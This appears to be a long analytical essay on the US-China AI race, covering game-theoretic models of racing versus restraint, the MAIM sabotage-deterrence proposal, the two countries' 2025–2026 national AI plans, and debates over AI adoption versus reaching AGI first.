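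His evidence that leads don't last is weaker than it looks. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but a gap in test scores is a poor measure of how many months one country is behind the other. Still, a lead of about seven months is a small gain compared with the loss of safeguards that may take years to rebuild. He is less persuasive in arguing that good rules speed up innovation, because much of the research he relies on is about environmental standards. A safety test that delays a model by three months has a drawback, even if it also has benefits.

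### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Whether to race depends on what the other country is likely to do. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government has a good reason to take a grave risk. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this kind of reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. But the American officials would decide differently if their own restraint lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

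The table below shows the same choice as a game, with the American payoff before the Chinese one. The first pair of numbers in each cell shows how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view of those who want to race. The second pair is 2 points lower for each country if either races, to represent the fear that the winner will lose control and everyone will suffer.

| | China holds back | China races |
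|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 → 3, 3 | 0, 4 → −2, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 → 2, −2 | 2, 2 → 0, 0 |

The first set of numbers is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The United States does better by racing whatever China does (4 rather than 3 if China holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if it races). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they held back. The second set is a Stag Hunt, in which the United States does better by holding back if China holds back (3 rather than 2) and by racing if China races (0 rather than −2).

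Changing the size of the payoffs without changing their order leaves the game the same but changes how much the players need to trust each other. With the second set of numbers, the United States should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that China will. If the fear of losing control subtracted 9 points instead of 2, the United States would need to be only 20% sure. Katzke and Futerman think restraint is so much better than a race that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still support an agreement. That follows only if both governments are very afraid of losing control.

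Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a Stag Hunt, but by different reasoning. They first lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, but the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because it may not bring dominance, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation has its own benefits. Their result therefore depends as much on the benefits of cooperation as on the dangers of a race. They take no position on whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, but they do not think any country can be certain of that. They also warn that if the US races, this might lead China to start racing too.

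Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much fear it would take. In their model a country either pauses or accepts a 15% chance that its AI will escape control. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Take two evenly matched countries in a contest where small differences in capability matter a lot. The formulas then give these results:

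- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses even if the other races.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

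The model is less encouraging when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader pauses, whatever its rival does, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the rival pauses too only when that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races to catch up, which is what Americans who oppose a pause expect China to do. An agreement would therefore require China to fear losing control more than the United States does, or to expect less from winning.

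Roussel and colleagues believe governments are becoming more afraid. They cite opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI summit in 2023, and President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety results. But Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, so official concern can also fall.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, although Schmidt and Wang had done a lot to promote competition with China. It argued that satellites would easily find the site, that many of the project's best researchers would have to be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait for the project to succeed. The paper also rejected a voluntary pause, because nobody could verify it and armed forces want the capabilities it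 would forbid.

"Superintelligence Strategy" calls its alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each great power would threaten to disable any project that looked like a bid to dominate the others. It would begin by spying on the project, and might then get an insider to tamper with the training data or have hackers covertly disrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. This sabotage would follow the example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. If covert methods failed, the attacker could openly disable cooling systems or power plants, then fire missiles at the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

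A data centre is hard to protect against these threats. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expected its project to fail would not start it, and they think the great powers are already more or less in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres, and build them far from cities.

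Critics doubt that governments could identify the right projects to sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion, but sabotage has to come before the event it is meant to prevent. Satellite photographs can show a data centre but not what is being trained inside it. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to detect, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no way to stop them through sabotage. They also worry that a government might wrongly conclude that a rival's project was nearly finished and bomb a building used for something else.

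It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, and companies train larger models every year for commercial reasons, so no obvious line separates ordinary business from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list the choice of thresholds among the problems with no neat technical solution. Deterrence also works only on people who believe in it, and if Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an industrial technology, they may neither make such a threat nor take an American one seriously.

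MAIM also risks escalation. Even in wartime, cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target. If AI helps laboratories improve their defences, the quieter forms of sabotage may stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether MAIM is more likely than a race to lead to nuclear war. They accept the best argument for it, that it could buy time even if it didn't last.

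### What cooperation would need

Arms control is rare partly because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is keeping its promise may also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by political scientists to argue that agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and plays little part in the ordinary economy. AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and the economy would not yet depend on it.

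That distinction is harder to draw than they suggest. Private companies develop the most advanced American models and sell access to them, so the project to be banned may closely resemble the business to be protected. Katzke and Futerman also recognise that inspectors would have a harder job if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so limits on large data centres would only delay it.

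Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of a race would be enough to deter leaders once they understood it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident and want penalties, perhaps severe economic sanctions, but admit there are few concrete plans.

The two countries could start by sharing methods for keeping a superintelligence under control, which needs no inspectors. Neither wants the other to lose control of one, so each gains by giving the other its methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without permission. AI is a harder case, because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army.

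## 2025 and 2026: the American and Chinese national plans

The case for racing assumes that China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does. Both governments published a national AI plan in the summer of 2025, five weeks apart, and neither plan mentions AGI or superintelligence. The American plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, while the Chinese plan is mostly about putting AI to use.

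### The American plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins by stating that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan compares this to the space race, but a contest over whose chips, models and applications the world uses has no single achievement, like the moon landing, that would decide it.

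The proposals fall under three "pillars". To speed up innovation, the government would remove regulations, support open-weight models and encourage more organisations to use AI. For infrastructure, it would grant permits faster for data centres, chip factories and power stations. The third pillar, diplomacy and security, covers exports of American AI to allies, stricter chip controls and tests of frontier models.

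The American plan mentions China by name in only three places. The White House worries that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has quickly expanded its grid. It wants officials to check whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to resist Chinese influence in the bodies that set international standards. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries". To keep advanced chips from them, it suggests verifying where the chips are and restricting chipmaking machine components that current rules don't cover.

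The White House wants America to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to fund research into possible successors to today's language models. It admits that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It proposes research on understanding and controlling models, largely so that the armed forces can rely on them. Under its plan, officials would test frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or weapons, partly because foreign models will probably have the same abilities soon. Intelligence agencies would gather information on foreign frontier projects.

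Much of the rest of the American plan resembles Chinese policy documents. The White House says the main bottleneck is slow adoption by large organisations, especially in healthcare, rather than a shortage of models. It calls for a "try-first" culture and for "sandboxes" in which companies can quickly test AI tools with regulators' support. Every federal employee whose work could benefit would get access to a frontier language model. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would regularly compare how far American and rival security forces have adopted AI.

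### What Washington has carried out

Trump signed three executive orders on 23 July, the day the plan came out. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, the House Science Committee's briefing for a January 2026 hearing, summarises them. One requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Another sets up a programme to export American chips, models and applications as a package. The third eases permitting for large data centres, such as those that draw more than 100 megawatts.

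By the time of the hearing, the National Science Foundation had offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI. It had also promised $75 million for open AI models for science, to which Nvidia is adding $77 million. In June 2025, the administration restructured Biden's AI Safety Institute into CAISI, the industry's main government contact for testing. CAISI later measured how far DeepSeek and Kimi trail American models.

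The administration has been less consistent on chips. The plan treats denying compute to adversaries as a matter of national security, but that same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China, and in December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 there too.

With these measures, the government has mostly made it easier for private companies to build what they choose, and several of them are trying to build AGI. None of the measures amounts to the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI that the US-China commission had asked for.

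### AI Plus

China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), released its "opinions" on AI Plus on 26 August. Despite the name, opinions of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments. They cover six fields:

| Field | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models and datasets; AI in biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G |
| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; farm robots and drones |
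| Consumption | AI phones, cars, home devices and wearables; apps for companionship |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, elder care, training in AI skills |
| Governance | Disaster warnings, policing, control of online content, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Help for poorer countries; a central role for the United Nations |

The best-known targets are for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The terminals listed in the opinions include connected cars, smartphones, computers, robots, home devices and wearables. An agent is a program that carries out tasks with little supervision.

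The State Council doesn't define the rate any further. It could be a share of people, households, companies or devices sold. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, summarises the targets as the adoption of AI applications "such as" terminals and agents, which makes the category broader still. The 90% target therefore doesn't mean that AI will run 90% of the economy. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, China could get a long way towards the target as people replace their old phones. It could also meet the target without any advance in frontier AI.

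The later sections of the opinions go beyond applications, calling for basic research, new model architectures, more efficient training, better AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country would need all of these whether it wanted AGI or better factory software.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, coordinates the work, and ministries write versions for their own sectors. The manufacturing version, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, calls for selecting 1,000 companies as benchmarks and developing two or three with global influence. The National Development and Reform Commission (2025) and the National Energy Administration jointly issued a version for energy.

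Provinces and large cities add their own targets. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), its AI plan for the years to 2030, repeats the 90% target for terminals, agents "and other applications", and sets a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core "intelligent economy" industries. That is a quarter of the national goal set in 2017 for the core AI industry in 2030, which was 1 trillion yuan. Chongqing may expect exceptional growth, but it is more likely that officials now include more in the total.

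Numerical targets can also produce waste. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments raced to build data centres to meet their targets, often regardless of demand or grid capacity. Beijing is now trying to regain control over where they build.

### Xi's study session and the Five-Year Plan

On 25 April 2025, four months before AI Plus, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told officials to be "strongly oriented toward applications". He also wanted China to "win superiority in the field of AI", which he said would take breakthroughs in basic theory, high-end chips and software.

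China specialists drew different conclusions from these remarks in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought Beijing saw a competition it could win through adoption rather than a race to AGI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought Chinese leaders feared that the United States would reach AGI first and use it against them, and summed up their response as "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner was struck by how little the message had changed. The summary mentions neither AGI nor language models, and the professor who lectured the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision and pattern recognition.

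Loke's reading fits the text better on applications, and Triolo's fits it better on chips. But all the commentators were interpreting an official summary about a page long, which ChinaTalk calls one of "precious few" direct statements by Xi on AI.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. It expands AI Plus, promises more computing power, and directs officials to study whether to build ultra-large computing clusters. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan also prioritises the armed forces' transition to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and autonomous systems.

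The Chinese plan also states that China will "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in the English version given in Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The clause follows a list of other technologies to encourage, including agents and robots. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers the translation "general-purpose AI" because the Chinese term describes how widely a system can be used, not how closely it resembles a person. The plan's next sentence supports her translation, since it contrasts general-purpose language models with models for particular industries. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves out general AI. This suggests that general AI is a long-term research interest and not an urgent one.

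Chorzempa finds the American and Chinese plans more alike than their reputations suggest. Each treats AI as central to a strategic competition, aims to speed up both development and adoption, and favours open models despite the risks. He sees the largest difference in the role of the state. Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants to build a complete supply of chips, computing networks and data that doesn't depend on the United States.

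### Public and private money

Neither the Action Plan nor AI Plus contains a budget, and the figures available for the two countries mostly measure different things.

The largest American spending figure is for private companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The two National Science Foundation commitments total at most $175 million, which those four companies would spend in about two and a half hours. Federal funding for chips is larger than those commitments, with the Commerce Department's standards institute managing $7.4 billion for semiconductor research.

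The closest Chinese figure is the US-China commission's estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led semiconductor investment since 2014. That estimate covers a whole industry over a decade, while the American sum covers only research, so their ratio means little.

Triolo also reports that Chinese banks' loans to small and medium technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025. This figure is not comparable to the $650 billion, because borrowers have to repay loans and many of these firms have nothing to do with AI.

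Some Chinese state support for AI doesn't appear as AI spending. Charles Sun of Yale describes a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20% price advantage when agencies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by up to half. Sun argues that the state makes it cheaper for companies to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build particular models.

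The most important comparison for AGI is between companies, because they pay for the largest training runs in both countries. American companies are far ahead. Anthropic, for example, spends much more on compute than MiniMax and Zhipu.

### Did China's policy shift?

Much of China's 2017 AI plan was already about applications, so the documents don't support the common story that China later turned from the ambitions of 2017 to practical applications. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, the government published *Guiding Opinions on Accelerating Scenario Innovation* (CSET's translation) to promote practical uses of AI, which officials call "scenarios".

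Interest in general AI has been less steady. In April 2023, amid the excitement over ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The South China Morning Post translated this as "artificial general intelligence", and ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* as "general artificial intelligence". ChinaTalk thought it was the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* also suggests "general-purpose artificial intelligence" as a possible translation. It quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*: an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition is ambitious but doesn't require the system to match a skilled person.

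Cities and provinces soon followed. In May 2023 the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) issued measures to develop the "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) sector", as its own English version puts it. The city planned a public computing centre, shared training data, work on large models, and uses in government and medical services, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development*. In November, Guangdong announced 22 measures for a "general artificial intelligence industry", according to InvestHK's *Guangdong issued "22 Implementation Opinions" on development of the General Artificial Intelligence*.

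In these programmes, "artificial general intelligence" must mean, at least mainly, large models like ChatGPT, although the titles suggest a race to AGI. A city cannot arrange for hospitals to use a technology that doesn't exist. The Chinese press used the term the same way. Jin (2023), in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*, refers to the "rapid development of artificial general intelligence" as something already under way. The article also reports Beijing's target of 10% annual growth in its core AI industry, to 300 billion yuan by 2025.

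According to an account quoted in *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025), some delegates at the annual meetings of China's legislature cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but by 2024 most considered AGI a distant goal with little connection to the country's economic problems. General AI is absent from Xi's April 2025 remarks and from AI Plus. It reappears in the Five-Year Plan, which lists a brain-inspired general intelligence system among its goals for brain research and includes the clause on exploring development paths.

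Analysts disagree about how significant that clause is. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, says that the Chinese phrase has been in AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" may be the better translation. Another participant points out that a five-year plan carries more weight than other documents because its priorities usually affect officials' promotions. That is a good reason to take the clause seriously, though an instruction to "explore" gives officials no numerical target.

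The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) makes the strongest claim of a shift toward AGI. It argues that Beijing treats AGI and applications as mutually reinforcing, and that AI Plus ties frontier models to industrial upgrading. The first point is sound, since widespread use brings in money and data for better models. But AI Plus never uses the term AGI, so the argument depends on counting any support for advanced models as support for AGI, which would mean that most governments with an AI policy are pursuing AGI.

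China's plans have therefore consistently focused on applying AI, while general AI has been a minor aim that appears in some plans but not others. AI as a whole has clearly become more important, going from one technology among many in 2021 to something that Beijing expects to transform every part of the economy.

### Why Beijing favours applications

Slow growth is the simplest explanation for China's focus on applications. The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2023 that Beijing hoped AI would raise industrial productivity in an economy weakened by the after-effects of the pandemic, slowing exports and rivalry with the United States. AI that makes a factory more efficient next year serves that goal better than a research project that might succeed in ten years.

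China would also be using its strengths, which the State Council lists as abundant data, a complete industrial system and many places to apply AI. Brookings adds that Chinese companies can make hardware cheaply and in large numbers, which gives them an advantage in robots, self-driving vehicles and smart devices.

A third explanation is that China lacks the chips to do anything else. Brookings argues that American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on compute. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, acknowledges that computing power is insufficient and that China still trails in some technologies. It also argues that the global contest has moved from technical performance to whole industries, which is a convenient view for a country that is behind on performance.

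Chip scarcity can't be the original reason for China's focus on applications, though, because the policies of 2017 and July 2022 came before the chip controls of October 2022. It has probably strengthened an existing preference. If scarcity were the whole explanation, Beijing might turn to AGI as soon as it had enough chips, but a government worried about growth would still want AI in its factories.

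Political control is harder to assess. AI Plus includes using AI for policing and for identifying information online. CSET judges, in its introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), which covers a session on internet censorship, that Xi seems to see AI more as a help to the Party's control than as a threat to it. That gives the Party a reason to spread today's AI. Some observers assume that the Party would never permit an AGI it might not control. Costigan disagrees and expects officials to tolerate AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safeguards.

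### What policy documents can show about intentions

Governments often write most about what they lack. Ben Murphy, who translates Chinese policy for CSET, explains that state universities and institutes produce a much larger share of research breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and that companies have trouble turning them into products. The emphasis on application is partly an attempt to fix this. Schaefer cites a similar weakness in computing, where China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. So neither the Chinese focus on applications nor the White House's complaints about slow adoption prove a lack of interest in frontier AI, including AGI.

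The American Action Plan leaves out AGI, yet American companies are openly trying to build it, and the administration supports them with permits, energy and export policy. Leaving AGI out of a national plan therefore doesn't show that a government isn't racing towards it. Chinese policy could similarly help Chinese companies with the same ambition.

The documents are better evidence of what officials must work on. Chinese ministries and provinces have targets for devices, companies and industrial output, but nobody has published a target for reaching AGI. Beijing's allocation of resources was consistent with these priorities, at least up to 2025. Loke observed that the government had tried to make compute and data available across the country instead of concentrating them in a few chosen AGI companies. Under the Five-Year Plan, officials are to study ultra-large clusters. These could change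 how resources are allocated, because a cluster large enough to serve thousands of factories might also be large enough to train a frontier model.

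## The argument that adoption matters more than reaching AGI first

A Chinese government that puts applications first may still be competing with the United States. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by putting new technology to wide use, much more than by inventing it first. Several prominent Americans have used similar reasoning to argue that the United States is pursuing the wrong goal. Ding thought the United States was better placed than China.

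### Ding's theory

Ding focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries, and make other inventions more useful. These technologies take a long time to raise productivity because companies have to reorganise their work and train people. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains showed up only in the 1990s. Ding argues that the countries that do best over such a long period have what he calls "skill infrastructure", meaning schools and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to their own industries.

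The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. The IMF's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), a review of Ding's book, uses British cotton to contrast this theory with Ding's. Cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but textiles accounted for only a small part of Britain's later growth in productivity. Ding attributes that growth to the spread of machinery and factories through many industries.

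### Why Germany's chemists were not enough

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had many of the world's best chemists and a strong system of scientific education. But the United States became the most productive large economy, which suggests that dominating a new industry is not enough to lead in productivity. Ding attributes the American lead to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal.

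Precise machine tools make interchangeable parts, which workers can assemble without filing each one by hand. Factories could use much the same tools to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles, and an improvement in one industry soon helped the others. American manufacturers adopted these methods very widely. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, two of the reviewers point out that even in chemistry, the United States gained by applying basic processes across many industries.

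If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of six or seven months at the frontier will matter little, because the follower will have equally good models long before most of the economic gains arrive. It will matter more whether insurers, hospitals and medium-sized factories can find people who know how to use the models. Ding concluded that the United States was "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI", since its computer scientists work in more parts of the economy. He gave less weight to China's research spending, papers and patents, which measure invention.

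Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, objected that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that few politicians will plan for benefits decades away. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, wanted Ding to specify which training institutions work, rather than identify the good ones by their results. A fourth, David Kang, argued that because China has four times as many people as the United States, it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replied that national power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's GDP is about 65% of America's, below the 71% that Japan's reached at its peak. But Kang's point has some force for AI, since a large training run costs the same no matter how many people share the expense.

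### "The wrong finish line"

In August 2025 Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu argued that AGI was distracting American technology companies while China prioritised near-term applications, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. Schmidt had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy* only five months earlier. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's joint AI centre, and Kevin Frazier of the legal publication Lawfare made a similar case in *Foreign Policy* that September. "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy," they wrote, as quoted in Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025). They wanted the United States to invest at least as much in adoption as in AGI.

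Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked in October whether America was racing toward "the wrong finish line". In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he wondered what a country that reached AGI six months before the other could do with that lead to put itself in a different position. He thought China was more interested in building AI into the physical economy. In Wuhan, for example, the authorities were linking traffic cameras and other sensors with self-driving vehicles. He accepted that large language models might still transform science and office work.

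Shanahan and Frazier's argument holds only if AGI is distant or unattainable, while Froman's could hold even if AGI arrives soon, provided six months is too short to matter. All of them think China has the better approach to adoption. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that AGI is not Beijing's goal. But that is evidence of what Chinese policymakers want, which is easier to establish than how widely Chinese people and companies use AI.

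### Who uses AI more

CSIS compares three surveys that differ on which country is ahead: one by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes, one by McKinsey and one by Microsoft. The table also includes figures for factory robots from CSIS and Froman.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
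| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |
| Factory robots installed during 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,000 |

A survey of organisations may count a company with one small trial the same as a company that relies on AI every day. In the SAS survey, a smaller share of American than Chinese organisations used AI, but a slightly larger share had fully implemented it. Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States. Having more users gives Chinese companies a bigger market and more data, but the percentages are a better guide to how deeply AI has spread through each economy, which is the focus of Ding's theory.

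China has five times as many robots as the United States, but by Microsoft's figures it also has more than four times as many people of working age. Its lead per person is therefore much smaller, with about 2.1 robots for every 1,000 working-age people compared with 1.8 in the United States. That lead is growing, because China installed about twice as many robots per person in 2024. However, many factory robots repeat fixed movements without any AI, so these figures measure automation more than the adoption of AI.

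American companies are far ahead in paid AI. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. These companies' customers may live anywhere, so the figures don't measure adoption within each country. Revenue also misses much of the use of open-weight models, such as Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Chinese companies use relatively little cloud computing, which CSIS thinks will make it harder for them to deploy and upgrade AI at scale.

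China is ahead in robots, the United States is ahead in individual use and sales, and the surveys of organisations are inconclusive. Martin Chorzempa also doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he distinguishes between adoption at home, adoption abroad and the race for frontier capabilities; a country could lead in one and trail in the others.

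### Targets and showcases

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, argued in December 2026 that many claims about China's advantages mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, or single examples for the overall situation. Froman made the first mistake in his column when he wrote that China's five-year plan called for AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035, and that this spread was "already measurable". The first two figures match the AI Plus targets for smart terminals and agents, and targets for later years could not show what Chinese factories were doing in 2025.

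He also cited a ministry's estimate that more than 60% of large manufacturers would be combining AI with manufacturing by the end of 2025, which was still a forecast when he wrote. His best evidence was that nearly half of the new manufacturing equipment sold in China the year before had functions such as machine vision or predictive maintenance. But a factory may never use these functions, or may gain little from them.

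Humanoid robots are the most eye-catching example. At the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology event in Beijing, state news agency reporters celebrated robots that served coffee and did backflips. According to the China Media Project, one of China's leading AI scientists warned the same forum that the industry had an unrealistic image of itself. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the country's humanoids are cheaper than Western ones but still far from fully autonomous, and that their cost would have to fall by at least half before they made commercial sense.

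A better argument for China's approach is that China could trail in chatbots and still pull ahead in factories. Research described by the Harvard Kennedy School finds that putting AI to wide use in the physical economy takes local governments that act on central guidance, state investors, manufacturers willing to try robots on the factory floor, and a big domestic market. Having the best language model doesn't give a country any of these. The same system can, however, be hard on the companies that supply the technology. CSIS reports that total profits in China's electric-vehicle industry fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024 as subsidised firms competed, which was good for buyers but left less money for research.

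### When a frontier lead compounds

Ding's theory depends on people being slow to learn new skills. AGI could make this matter less by doing much of the engineering needed to put AI to use. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers. With recursive self-improvement, the leader's technology could also keep improving faster than a follower can put the older version to use.

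Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, models a leader and a follower to find out when this would happen. The gap in income per person between them is

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + adoption gap).

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. In its simplest form, the case for adoption is that, leaving capital aside, a follower whose technology is half as good can match the leader if its people and AI together supply twice as much effective labour.

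The technology gap also changes over time. Once any head start has faded, it changes each year by

λ × technology gap + β × adoption gap.

The number λ is negative when rivals copy faster than the leader moves ahead. At −0.25, a technology lead would halve in a little under three years if nothing else affected it. λ is positive when better AI speeds up the next improvement enough to outweigh copying. At 0.5, the highest value Sytsma tries, the logarithm of the lead doubles about every 17 months. A follower would have to expand its use of AI faster and faster to keep up, and would eventually run short of chips.

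Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen settings, simulating 20 years each time. In about half the runs, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, and 96% of those runs had a positive λ. He drew λ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, which makes it positive in about five runs out of eight, so the result is not a forecast. The leader reached a hundredfold advantage in roughly 78% of runs with self-improving AI and 5% of runs without it. The model therefore strongly supports the counter-argument if AI can speed up its own development enough, but it can't show whether AI will.

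Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that people can keep it under control. Both assumptions favour the leader. In a real economy, however capable the AI, hospitals would still need approval for new treatments and companies would still have to build factories.

Adoption can compound too. β measures how much wide use improves the technology, for example by producing data, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in the technology speed up adoption. If chips are plentiful, a leader can pull away even when its technology and adoption leads would both fade on their own, as long as β × ρ exceeds the product of the two fade rates. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both fade rates are 0.2. The gap grows because β × ρ is 0.81 and the product of the fade rates is only 0.04. In another example, AI progress has stalled, and the follower catches up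 because β × ρ is 0.005 and the product of the fade rates is 0.0625.

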